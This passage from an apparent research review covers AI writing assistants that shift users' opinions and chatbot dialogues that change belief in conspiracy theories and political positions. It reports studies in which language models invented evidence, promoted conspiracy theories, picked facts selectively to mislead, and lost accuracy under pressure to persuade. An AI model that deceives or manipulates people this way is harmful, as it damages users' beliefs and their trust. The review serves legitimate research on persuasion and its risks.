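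Jakesch and colleagues also used a language model to sort the suggestions and people's text into 20 topics. Compared with the control group, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the assistants' slant probably caused these differences. People with either assistant also covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

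Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97. Part of this increase comes from pasted text, so the words people typed themselves are more informative about their thinking. Seeing a suggestion multiplied the odds that they wrote about the topic in their own words by 1.65 (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 1.82). If 20% of people would otherwise have raised a topic, these figures correspond to about 50% and 29%.

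The 1.65 figure probably overstates the effect. Each suggestion continued what the person had just typed, so someone who had already started on addiction was more likely to receive a suggestion about addiction. Topics that come easily to everyone would also appear often in both the suggestions and people's own writing. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. The interviews make it plausible that suggestions give people ideas, but the logs can't show how often this happens.

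### When the AI writes the whole opinion

Many people instead tell AI roughly what they think and let it write the text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues studied this with 1,501 UK adults in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). For each of three political proposals, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave one of these three inputs to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote its own paragraph. They asked the participant to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

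Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph for explaining their view to someone. In roughly half of those cases, they said it also reflected their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers, who didn't know AI was involved, rated both versions. The AI-assisted paragraphs made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, and much more informative. The differences were largest when the model had received only a rating or bullet points, and about half as large when it had a full paragraph to improve or rewrite.

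Writers generally disliked the idea of AI making them look more extreme, yet they approved text that did so. Among another 669 writers, explicit warnings about this did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. When the researchers reduced the exaggeration by selecting among several drafts, the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Many writers had liked seeming clear and confident, and the selected drafts made them seem less so.

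This evidence concerns how readers see a writer, and a paragraph can misrepresent a writer's view without changing it. Röttger and colleagues' writers had also rated the proposal and put their reasons into words before they saw any AI text, whereas Jakesch and colleagues' participants saw suggestions while still working out what to say. Treating the writer's own paragraph as the standard is also a weakness, because a hesitant writer may understate a firm opinion, in which case the AI version could be more accurate.

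The low rate of editing still matters for two reasons. First, it weakens the common safeguard of asking people to approve a text, because their approval is poor evidence that they checked it closely. The same problem arises when a researcher shows people an AI's summary of their values and counts their agreement as endorsement. Second, people end up with statements in their own name that are stronger than the ones they would have made. Three theories from psychology suggest how such a statement, or the work of writing it, might change the person's view.

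### Dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning

Williams-Ceci named the three theories to Dolan and said her team had not designed its writing experiments to choose between them. Psychologists developed all three theories, decades before language models, to explain why people who argue for a position tend to move towards it.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. In the classic experiment, reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell a woman waiting outside that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5. The control group, who hadn't told anyone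 anything, averaged −0.45, the $20 group averaged −0.05, and the $1 group averaged +1.35.

According to Festinger and Carlsmith, the students paid $20 felt little conflict because the money was a good enough reason to say something untrue. The students paid $1 lacked that justification, so they eased their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been enjoyable. Each group had only 20 people, but the result was striking because a simple theory of incentives would predict the opposite.

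Daryl Bem thought the effect could be explained without discomfort. In his theory of self-perception, people often work out their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances. Bem had other people listen to a man praise the dull tasks and told them how much he had been paid. They judged that the man paid $1 had enjoyed the tasks more than the man paid $20. As the reference article *Self perception theory* explains, Bem reasoned that if observers can infer the attitude without access to the person's feelings, the person may be inferring it the same way.

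Dissonance theory and self-perception theory differ on whether discomfort causes the change in attitude. In an experiment the article describes, participants took an inactive pill, and some expected it to make them tense. Participants who expected tension and then freely agreed to argue against their own view didn't change their attitude. According to dissonance theory, they blamed the pill for their discomfort, so they had no reason to relieve it by changing their minds. Self-perception theory has no obvious explanation, because the pill didn't alter what they wrote or why.

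Biased scanning places the cause earlier, in the thinking that goes into making a case, so it requires neither discomfort nor a finished text. Festinger and Carlsmith summarise two studies from the 1950s by Irving Janis and Bert King, who had people improvise a speech for a position they disagreed with. The speakers' opinions moved further towards that position than those of people who only heard the speech, or who read a prepared one aloud while concentrating on their delivery. Janis and King proposed that the improvisers convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments for it. If the shift depends on which arguments come to mind, it should shrink when people recall the other side's arguments before giving their opinion.

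Festinger and Carlsmith checked whether biased scanning could explain their result. They secretly recorded what each student told the woman, and two raters scored the recordings without knowing how much each student had been paid. The students paid $20 scored slightly higher than those paid $1 on every measure, including how fully and convincingly they argued. So arguing harder doesn't seem to explain the effect of the reward, although a recording can't capture arguments that a student thought of but didn't say.

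A much larger modern test gives dissonance theory less support. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,898 students, recruited through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most wrote arguments for a policy that students dislike, usually higher tuition fees. The researchers reminded some of these students that they were free to refuse and instructed the others to write. A third group freely chose to write on a neutral topic.

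Students who argued for the disliked policy ended up 0.26 SD more favourable to it than those who wrote on the neutral topic (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34). Whether they had a choice made no detectable difference. Under dissonance theory, choice should matter a great deal, because being told to write the essay gives students an excuse for arguing against their views, just as being paid $20 would. Students who wrote against their own views did report more discomfort, but the most uncomfortable tended to change least. If discomfort drove the change, one would expect the opposite, unless the students who changed their minds had already relieved their discomfort by doing so.

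In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that the shift after writing "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. But the shift fits the other two theories just as well. The missing effect of choice is also hard to explain by self-perception, since people who write what they are told learn little about their own attitudes. Biased scanning fits the missing effect best, because students told to argue for higher fees have to think of arguments just as volunteers do.

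### Which theory fits writing assistants?

Dissonance seems the least likely explanation for most people who write with a slanted assistant. Bhat and colleagues' participants mainly accepted sentences they agreed with or didn't mind, so they had little conflict to resolve. Dissonance may apply to people who accept a suggestion they disagree with just to finish.

Self-perception theory is consistent with participants' feeling of control, because someone who believes they chose every sentence freely will treat the finished post as good evidence of what they think. The theory should work best on topics where people have no firm opinion, which may include social media. It is less able to explain why debriefing failed in Williams-Ceci's experiment, since learning that the assistant was biased should have made the text weaker evidence of what participants thought. But participants who were sure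 the assistant hadn't affected them may have still regarded the text as entirely their own.

Suggestions shifted opinions more than a fixed list of arguments did, which suggests that the act of writing contributed to the shift. This seems to favour dissonance and self-perception, but Janis and King's version of biased scanning could also explain it, because they thought that people are moved by developing arguments and not just by hearing them. A suggestion that continues someone's own sentence may lead them to develop arguments much more than a list they read beforehand would. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues described such a change, saying that the suggestions had partly convinced them and "I started thinking less about the pros".

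The shift among people who accepted no suggestions is some evidence for biased scanning, since they had no borrowed sentences to justify or learn from. However, after reading the suggestions they may still have written slanted posts in their own words, which could have changed their views through dissonance or self-perception. They also chose not to accept suggestions, so they may have differed from the other participants from the start. Neither result shows which process is responsible, and more than one could affect the same writer.

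An experiment could separate the theories by adding a step between the writing and the survey. Researchers could randomly assign one group to list the best points against the assistant's side, which should undo much of any shift caused by biased scanning. Another group could see their posts with the AI's words highlighted, which should make the posts weaker evidence of their own attitudes. If neither step reduced the shift, dissonance would look more plausible, especially if people who reported discomfort while writing had changed their views the most.

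### Could a view formed in these ways be considered?

The three theories have different implications for whether a person would keep the new view on reflection. A view adopted to relieve dissonance is the least likely to last. The students paid $1 had learned nothing new about the task, and a student who realised that he liked it only because he had lied about it for a dollar would probably stop liking it. But discomfort at an inconsistency can also prompt reflection. In Rawls's account, people revise their views because a principle and a judgement conflict. Whether they would keep the revised view on reflection depends on whether they examine both the principle and the judgement or just settle on whatever they happen to have said.

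People sometimes discover their opinion by trying to write it down, and inferring a view from one's own writing is reasonable if the writing expresses what one thinks. A slanted assistant makes the writing less reliable evidence of that, because the text partly reflects the developer's choices and the writer can't easily tell which parts do. A view formed this way rests on a mistake about whose opinion the text expresses, but it could become considered if the writer learned where the sentences came from and still agreed with the reasons in them.

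Biased scanning comes closest to ordinary reasoning. The person holds the view because of arguments they have considered and accept, some of which may be new to them and sound. The problem is which arguments they considered. The writer who knew five good and five bad things about social media, but thought only of the bad ones, has not been deceived about any of them. They might give a different answer the next morning, when they remember the friends they made online. If they consider both lists and still think the harms are worse, it no longer matters much that an assistant brought up the harms first.

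## Dialogues that changed belief in conspiracy theories

A writer using a slanted assistant mostly sees one side of a question. In experiments on conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful people, participants first make their own case and a chatbot then argues against it. Participants therefore see two sides, although the chatbot has far more facts available than they do.

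*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *Science* in September 2024. Costello and colleagues suspected that believers had just never heard a good answer to their particular reasons. Many psychologists had argued instead that people hold these beliefs because the beliefs meet a need, such as for certainty or for feeling unique, and that evidence therefore does little to change them.

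### The 2024 experiments

Each participant described a theory they found credible and then the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with 50 for "uncertain". The researchers analysed only participants whose initial rating was 50 or above.

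They then randomly assigned participants to one of two conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's reasons and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. In the control group, it discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

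In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the larger second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). Both times, the treatment group lost about a fifth of its initial belief. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most people in the treatment group therefore still leaned towards their theory, but with less confidence.

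The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. On average, belief had hardly changed since the end of the conversation, with an estimated change of 0.03 points (−2.24 to 2.31) over two months. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original belief. Nearly all of the effect therefore lasted two months, compared with about 60% after three weeks for the chatbot that covertly promoted social media in Velez and colleagues' study.

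Belief also fell in theories that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known theories before and after. Among the theories a person had believed at the start, average belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's ratings probably fell because people selected for high ratings tend to give lower ones the second time. Two months later, the gap between the groups was still 5.3 points. This wider effect is not clearly evidence of a considered change, because someone who learns why the twin towers collapsed has no new information about the death of Princess Diana. They may have learned a general lesson, for example that thousands of people rarely keep a secret, or they may just have become more inclined to give theories lower ratings.

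In the second experiment, the treatment made people more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with other believers. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory was already low, and the treatment had no clear effect on it. These are intentions, which people can state without acting on them.

Costello and colleagues also hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 claims from a selection of the conversations. The fact-checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

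### Errors in the data and attempts to repeat the result

In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Such notices alert readers to possible problems while a journal looks into them. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, problems with the public dataset had made some of the paper's exact figures hard to reproduce. Costello and colleagues investigated and found that the rules for screening out participants differed between the paper and the analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The accepted manuscript also implies two different sizes for the first experiment, 774 people and about 762 (72.2% of 1,055).

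In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings would change. On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The screened samples are now 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original abstract gave a total of 2,190.

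The result on protests now comes from only one of the two survey waves in the second experiment, and the main margins of error were calculated with a simpler formula than the paper described. The revised abstract still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that remained two months later. The estimates in points given above are from the original paper, so the corrected ones may differ slightly. As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published a correction, and its evaluation may still be under way.

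Repeating an experiment with new participants is a better test of whether the effect is real than correcting the analysis of the original data. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. He also argued that journals should rerun every analysis from the original data and code before accepting a paper.

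Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, analyzed separate data from a public website that Costello and colleagues set up, where anyone could argue with the chatbot. Among visitors who finished and let researchers use their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. There was no control group, so the dialogue didn't necessarily cause these changes. The visitors were also unusual. More than two-thirds of those who gave a party preference leaned Democratic, and about a third of visitors refused to share their data, perhaps including some of the most suspicious. Dollman thinks the site's invitation to test their beliefs against an AI may have encouraged some visitors to resist changing their minds.

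### What the effect depends on

The dialogues combined several things that might change someone's mind: facts, a patient manner, a seemingly neutral source, and having the theory taken seriously. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time. They randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the experiment, all using GPT-4.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
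|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing; this closely followed the 2024 procedure | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | Told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| No facts | Told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| Concise | Asked the AI for replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Overt | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
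| Adversarial | Presented the conversation to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Abstracted summary | Left participants' own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
| Belief first | Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the baseline. The AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. This suggests that contradiction by a polite and fluent machine does little by itself. However, the instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

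The last two versions in the table address a possible problem with the measurement. The statement that participants rated often included their own evidence for the theory, so a lower rating might only mean that they doubted that evidence. The fall in ratings was no smaller when the researchers left the evidence out.

The other similarities are less certain, because each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of six or seven points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. This matters for the overt version because it is a kind of warning, and Orchinik and Rand found that a warning roughly halved the effect of chatbots that argued about politics. In this experiment, the estimated reduction was 1.8 points, with an interval from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 2.5. A halving looks unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of a third.

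In a second experiment with 903 people, Costello and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.2 and tested whether the back-and-forth matters. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue and 11.8 after a single message that answered the participant's stated reasons. In a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, it fell by 1.4. The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (58% to 101%). So most of the change doesn't require a conversation, and a well-informed person who wrote the same message would probably have much the same effect.

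These effects look larger than those in the writing experiments when expressed in SD, partly because everyone started at 50 or above, which narrowed the spread of the first ratings. In the baseline version, the SD was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. A fall of 10.9 points is 0.70 SD using the first SD and 0.44 using the second. Costello and colleagues use the average of the two SDs, which gives 0.54. The 2024 paper reports effects of 1.15 and 0.79 SD. The effect is large for a conversation of a few minutes on any of these measures, but points are safer for comparing studies.

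People who care most about a theory seem to change their belief slightly less than others. Among those who called their theory very or extremely important to their understanding of the world, the seven versions that included evidence lowered belief by 8 points, or 0.45 SD.

#### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

People may defer to an AI because they think it is impartial. To test this, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. All of them talked to GPT-4o. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference.

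Conspiracy beliefs fell by about 10 points in this experiment. Other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by about 5. In the group with the "expert" label, 45% later described their partner in ways that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the people who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5% versus 42.7%), but the result also held when Boissin and colleagues assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief.

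*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* (2026) reports that belief fell 7.1 points among people who knew their partner was an AI and rose 0.8 points in the control group. As the title indicates, the AI label appears to have been a handicap. This study and the previous one differ on whether the label does harm, but neither supports the idea that people changed their minds because an AI told them to.

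#### Facts, values and unfinished news

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI needs to appeal to people's values as well as to facts when a conspiracy theory is close to their political identity. The participants were 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. In one kind of dialogue, the AI tailored its information to the participant's claim. In the other, it also tailored its arguments to their values. Both lowered belief more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was incorrect did. Adding the appeal to values made no significant difference, but the AI checked the facts in both kinds of dialogue, so the experiment did not test an appeal to values alone.

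If the dialogues change belief mainly by presenting facts, they should be less effective when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an unrelated chat, the dialogue lowered belief in participants' own theories by 7.0 points after the first event and 7.5 after the second. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did.

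These effects are smaller than those in the 2024 paper, as we would expect if evidence matters, though the studies also differ in other ways. After the attempt on Trump's life, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI used less rebuttal and more advice to wait for evidence than it did in dialogues about older theories. The dialogue lowered belief in a plot without raising trust in the official explanation. Arguably, a careful person should have reached the same view at the time, since there was hardly an official explanation to trust.

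Costello and colleagues also tested whether this caution carried over to later events. Two months after the first experiment, police found a second gunman near Trump. People who had been through the dialogue were less likely than the others to think the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The dialogue had made no difference to people's suspicions about that event (an estimated 0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4), although the same participants scored 3.3 points lower on a general measure of conspiracy belief. The evidence that people learned a lasting habit of caution is mixed.

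### When the AI argues for the theory

All of these experiments used AI to argue against theories that are mostly false, so they can't show whether people changed their minds because the arguments were good or because the AI was skilled at arguing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. In three of the experiments, they allowed it to invent evidence.

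The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 14.1) and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it (12.2 to 15.1). In the second experiment, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points and rose by 11.9. The fall and the rise did not differ significantly in size in either experiment. Neither experiment had a group that received no persuasion, but the two groups in each moved apart by about 25 points. As in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, shifts in opposite directions suggest that the side the AI took caused the change.

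Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories more favourably than the one that argued against them. They thought its arguments were stronger, said they had learned more from it, and found it more collaborative, perhaps because it supported something they already half believed. They did not see it as more biased.

The two directions did differ in how often they produced large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing changes this large. However, the scale could explain part of the gap. People started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40.

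#### Requiring the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for conspiracy theories now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against them still lowered it by 11.0. An automated fact-check rated 5.9% of the AI's claims in favour of the theories as false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment.

Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI was told to promote a theory but failed to argue for it, often because it started giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, promotion had about 64% of the effect it had in the second experiment. The researchers recruited the two samples separately, and people in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average, so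 comparisons between the experiments are less reliable than comparisons within each one.

Even with the requirement, the AI could mislead people by choosing what to tell them. In the first two experiments, where the AI was free to lie, belief also rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. An AI can list real cases of government secrecy and leave out everything that counts against the theory, without saying anything false. Checking claims one by one won't catch this cherry-picking.

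The fourth experiment compared newer models with their usual safeguards.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote a theory (points) | Change when told to argue against it | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not reported separately | 3.6% |

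GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory when instructed to promote it. Of the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims was also the most effective at promoting the theory, though three models are too few to show that lying doesn't help. The developer's choices made a bigger difference here than anything participants did to protect themselves.

#### Correcting the record

It would have been wrong to leave people with beliefs the researchers had just planted, so everyone in the promotion groups read that the AI might have used false information, then had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below.

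One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

This comes close to the disclosure test, since participants learned that the AI had probably misled them, and the planted beliefs failed it. But the correction also included new arguments, so we don't know whether disclosure alone would have been enough. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also went through a correction, and their belief in the theory stayed lower. This is some evidence that the change didn't depend only on the false claims, although the second AI may have repeated true points against the theory while correcting the false ones.

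### Did people follow the evidence or the AI?

There is a good case that believers responded to evidence, as reflection requires. The effect shrank to about a third of its size when the AI gave no facts or reasoned arguments, and calling the AI an expert made no difference. In *Just the Facts*, people whose belief had fallen mostly said that facts and logic had persuaded them. Such explanations can be rationalisations, but they fit the experimental results. In the same paper, the dialogues had a larger effect on people who were more inclined to revise their beliefs when evidence goes against them, although the researchers measured this trait only after the conversation.

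People didn't simply drop whatever theory the AI argued against. About 1.2% of participants in the 2024 experiments named a theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI had the same instruction to argue against these theories, but belief in them rose by an estimated 6.5 points. The interval runs from −39 to 52, so this small group is weak evidence on its own, but its change in belief did differ significantly from that of the other participants.

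The other reading is that people followed whichever side the AI took. An AI that could lie moved uncertain people towards false theories about as far as it moved others away from them. In the four promotion experiments, people who trusted AI more moved more in both directions. The participant who went from 49 to 99 to 10 in a single sitting seems to have been agreeing with whatever the AI had just argued rather than weighing the evidence.

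These readings are compatible, because people can be sensitive to reasons and still be unable to check them. A claim about the temperature at which steel weakens sounds equally relevant whether it's true or false, and a participant in a five- or ten-minute conversation has no way to look it up. Costello and colleagues describe this kind of persuasion as "truth-blind from the receiver's side". If that is right, people respond in much the same way to an honest AI and a deceptive one, and whether they end up better informed depends on the AI's honesty. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the honest conversation is rational persuasion and the deceptive one is manipulation, even though the participant may not notice any difference.

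The experiments also tested different people. The 2024 participants were believers who could explain their own case, and their average rating in the later studies was above 80. Participants in the promotion experiments were undecided, which may have made them easier to move in any direction. Nobody has shown that an AI can turn firm sceptics into believers as readily as it moves believers towards doubt. There is also no two-month follow-up for planted beliefs, because the researchers corrected them within minutes.

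Some evidence suggests that planted beliefs are weaker. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. When the AI argued against their theory, the share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, public support rose by only about 9 points, just short of statistical significance, despite the large rise in belief. Perhaps people sensed that they couldn't defend the new belief well. They may also just have worried about looking foolish, which would stop someone from posting even a conspiracy theory they were sure of.

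The clearest way to tell whether people respond to evidence or follow the AI would be to let them hear both sides from equally capable AIs, in random order, and ask for their view a week later. If they respond to evidence, the order shouldn't matter much, and true theories should be believed more than false ones. If they follow the AI, those who heard the case for the theory last should believe it more. The corrections come closest to this test, but the debunking AI always came second, and participants already knew that the first AI had probably misled them.

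Such an experiment should also count outcomes other than a fall in belief as success. Dollman told the chatbot that the benefits of ketogenic diets might go beyond eating fewer calories, and gave this a 55% chance of being true. The chatbot argued against it as though Dollman had been certain of something absurd. Dollman would prefer a "CalibrationBot" that helped each person reach the level of confidence the evidence supports, which for some claims would mean raising their confidence.

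## Dialogues that changed views on policies and candidates

Chatbots also shift people's opinions about policies and candidates, and they seem to do it mainly by making many factual claims. Facts are less decisive on these questions than in a dispute over a conspiracy theory, where they usually support the chatbot's argument against it. Two people can agree on how much a tax would raise and still disagree about whether it is fair.

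### Arguments for 707 political positions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest experiments of this kind. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had 19 language models argue for 707 positions on subjects such as immigration, taxation and healthcare. This appears to be the study Simon describes, although he gives a lower number of participants.

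Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked to a model that tried to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Across all versions of the model, a conversation moved people 9.4 points on average towards the model's side. People who had disagreed with the position moved 15.2 points, enough to take someone from 40 to about 55.

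Hackenburg and colleagues also compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the AI | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer training for GPT-4o, with the model's size about the same | 3.5 |
| Having a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with only telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
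| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is perhaps the most surprising, because many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person. Two techniques that campaigners use also did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. In deep canvassing, the model draws out the person's views before making its case. In moral reframing, it presents the position as supported by the person's own moral values.

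The researchers think that the persuasive versions of the AI worked by giving people more information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across the eight strategies they tested, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with so few strategies, the confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all versions of the AI, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. These figures don't prove that the claims themselves made the AI more persuasive, because an instruction to use facts probably also changes a model's tone and the length of its replies.

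### The cost in accuracy

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with two professional fact-checkers' ratings, judged 81% of the models' claims to be more accurate than inaccurate. Telling the models to use facts made them less accurate, and the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to keep making claims eventually runs out of true ones.

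Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining all the most persuasive features would raise the average shift to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who had disagreed. Conversations with these features contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. That is roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, up from 5 and 1.

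The false claims may not have added much persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. However, the instruction to fabricate raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence.

### What remained after a month

One month later, the researchers again asked for the opinions of some participants who had talked to GPT-4o and of people who had only read a 200-word message it had written.

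| What participants did | Shift straight afterwards (points) | Shift a month later (points) | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, one of ten issues | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Conversation, one of a much wider set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| 200-word message, one of the ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

The conversation was clearly more persuasive than the message at first, by 2.9 points, but after a month that lead had shrunk by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2). The added effect of talking to the AI, beyond reading its case, therefore seems to have been mostly temporary. Perhaps people forget most of a long list of claims and remember one or two that struck them, which a short message can supply just as well.

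These opinions also faded much faster than the doubts that chatbots raised about conspiracy theories, nearly all of which lasted two months. This may be because someone who has just come to support a tax will soon hear from people who strongly oppose it, while those who learn that the main evidence for a conspiracy theory was faked may never hear anyone defend the theory again.

### Candidates in three elections

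In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues report an experiment with 2,306 Americans two months before the 2024 US presidential election. Participants said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

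Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, which Waldron describes as about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. Likely Harris voters moved less towards Trump, by 1.51 points according to Waldron and more than two according to Smithsonian Magazine. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), chatbots produced shifts of about 10 points among voters who opposed a candidate.

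The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to countries, so the experiments don't show why Americans moved less. One plausible reason is that most Americans already knew a lot about Trump and had made up their minds. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports two findings that fit this explanation. People who knew less about politics were easier to persuade, and the largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts. Many of them had probably never thought much about psychedelics. A large shift may therefore often mean that someone has formed an opinion for the first time rather than changed a considered one.

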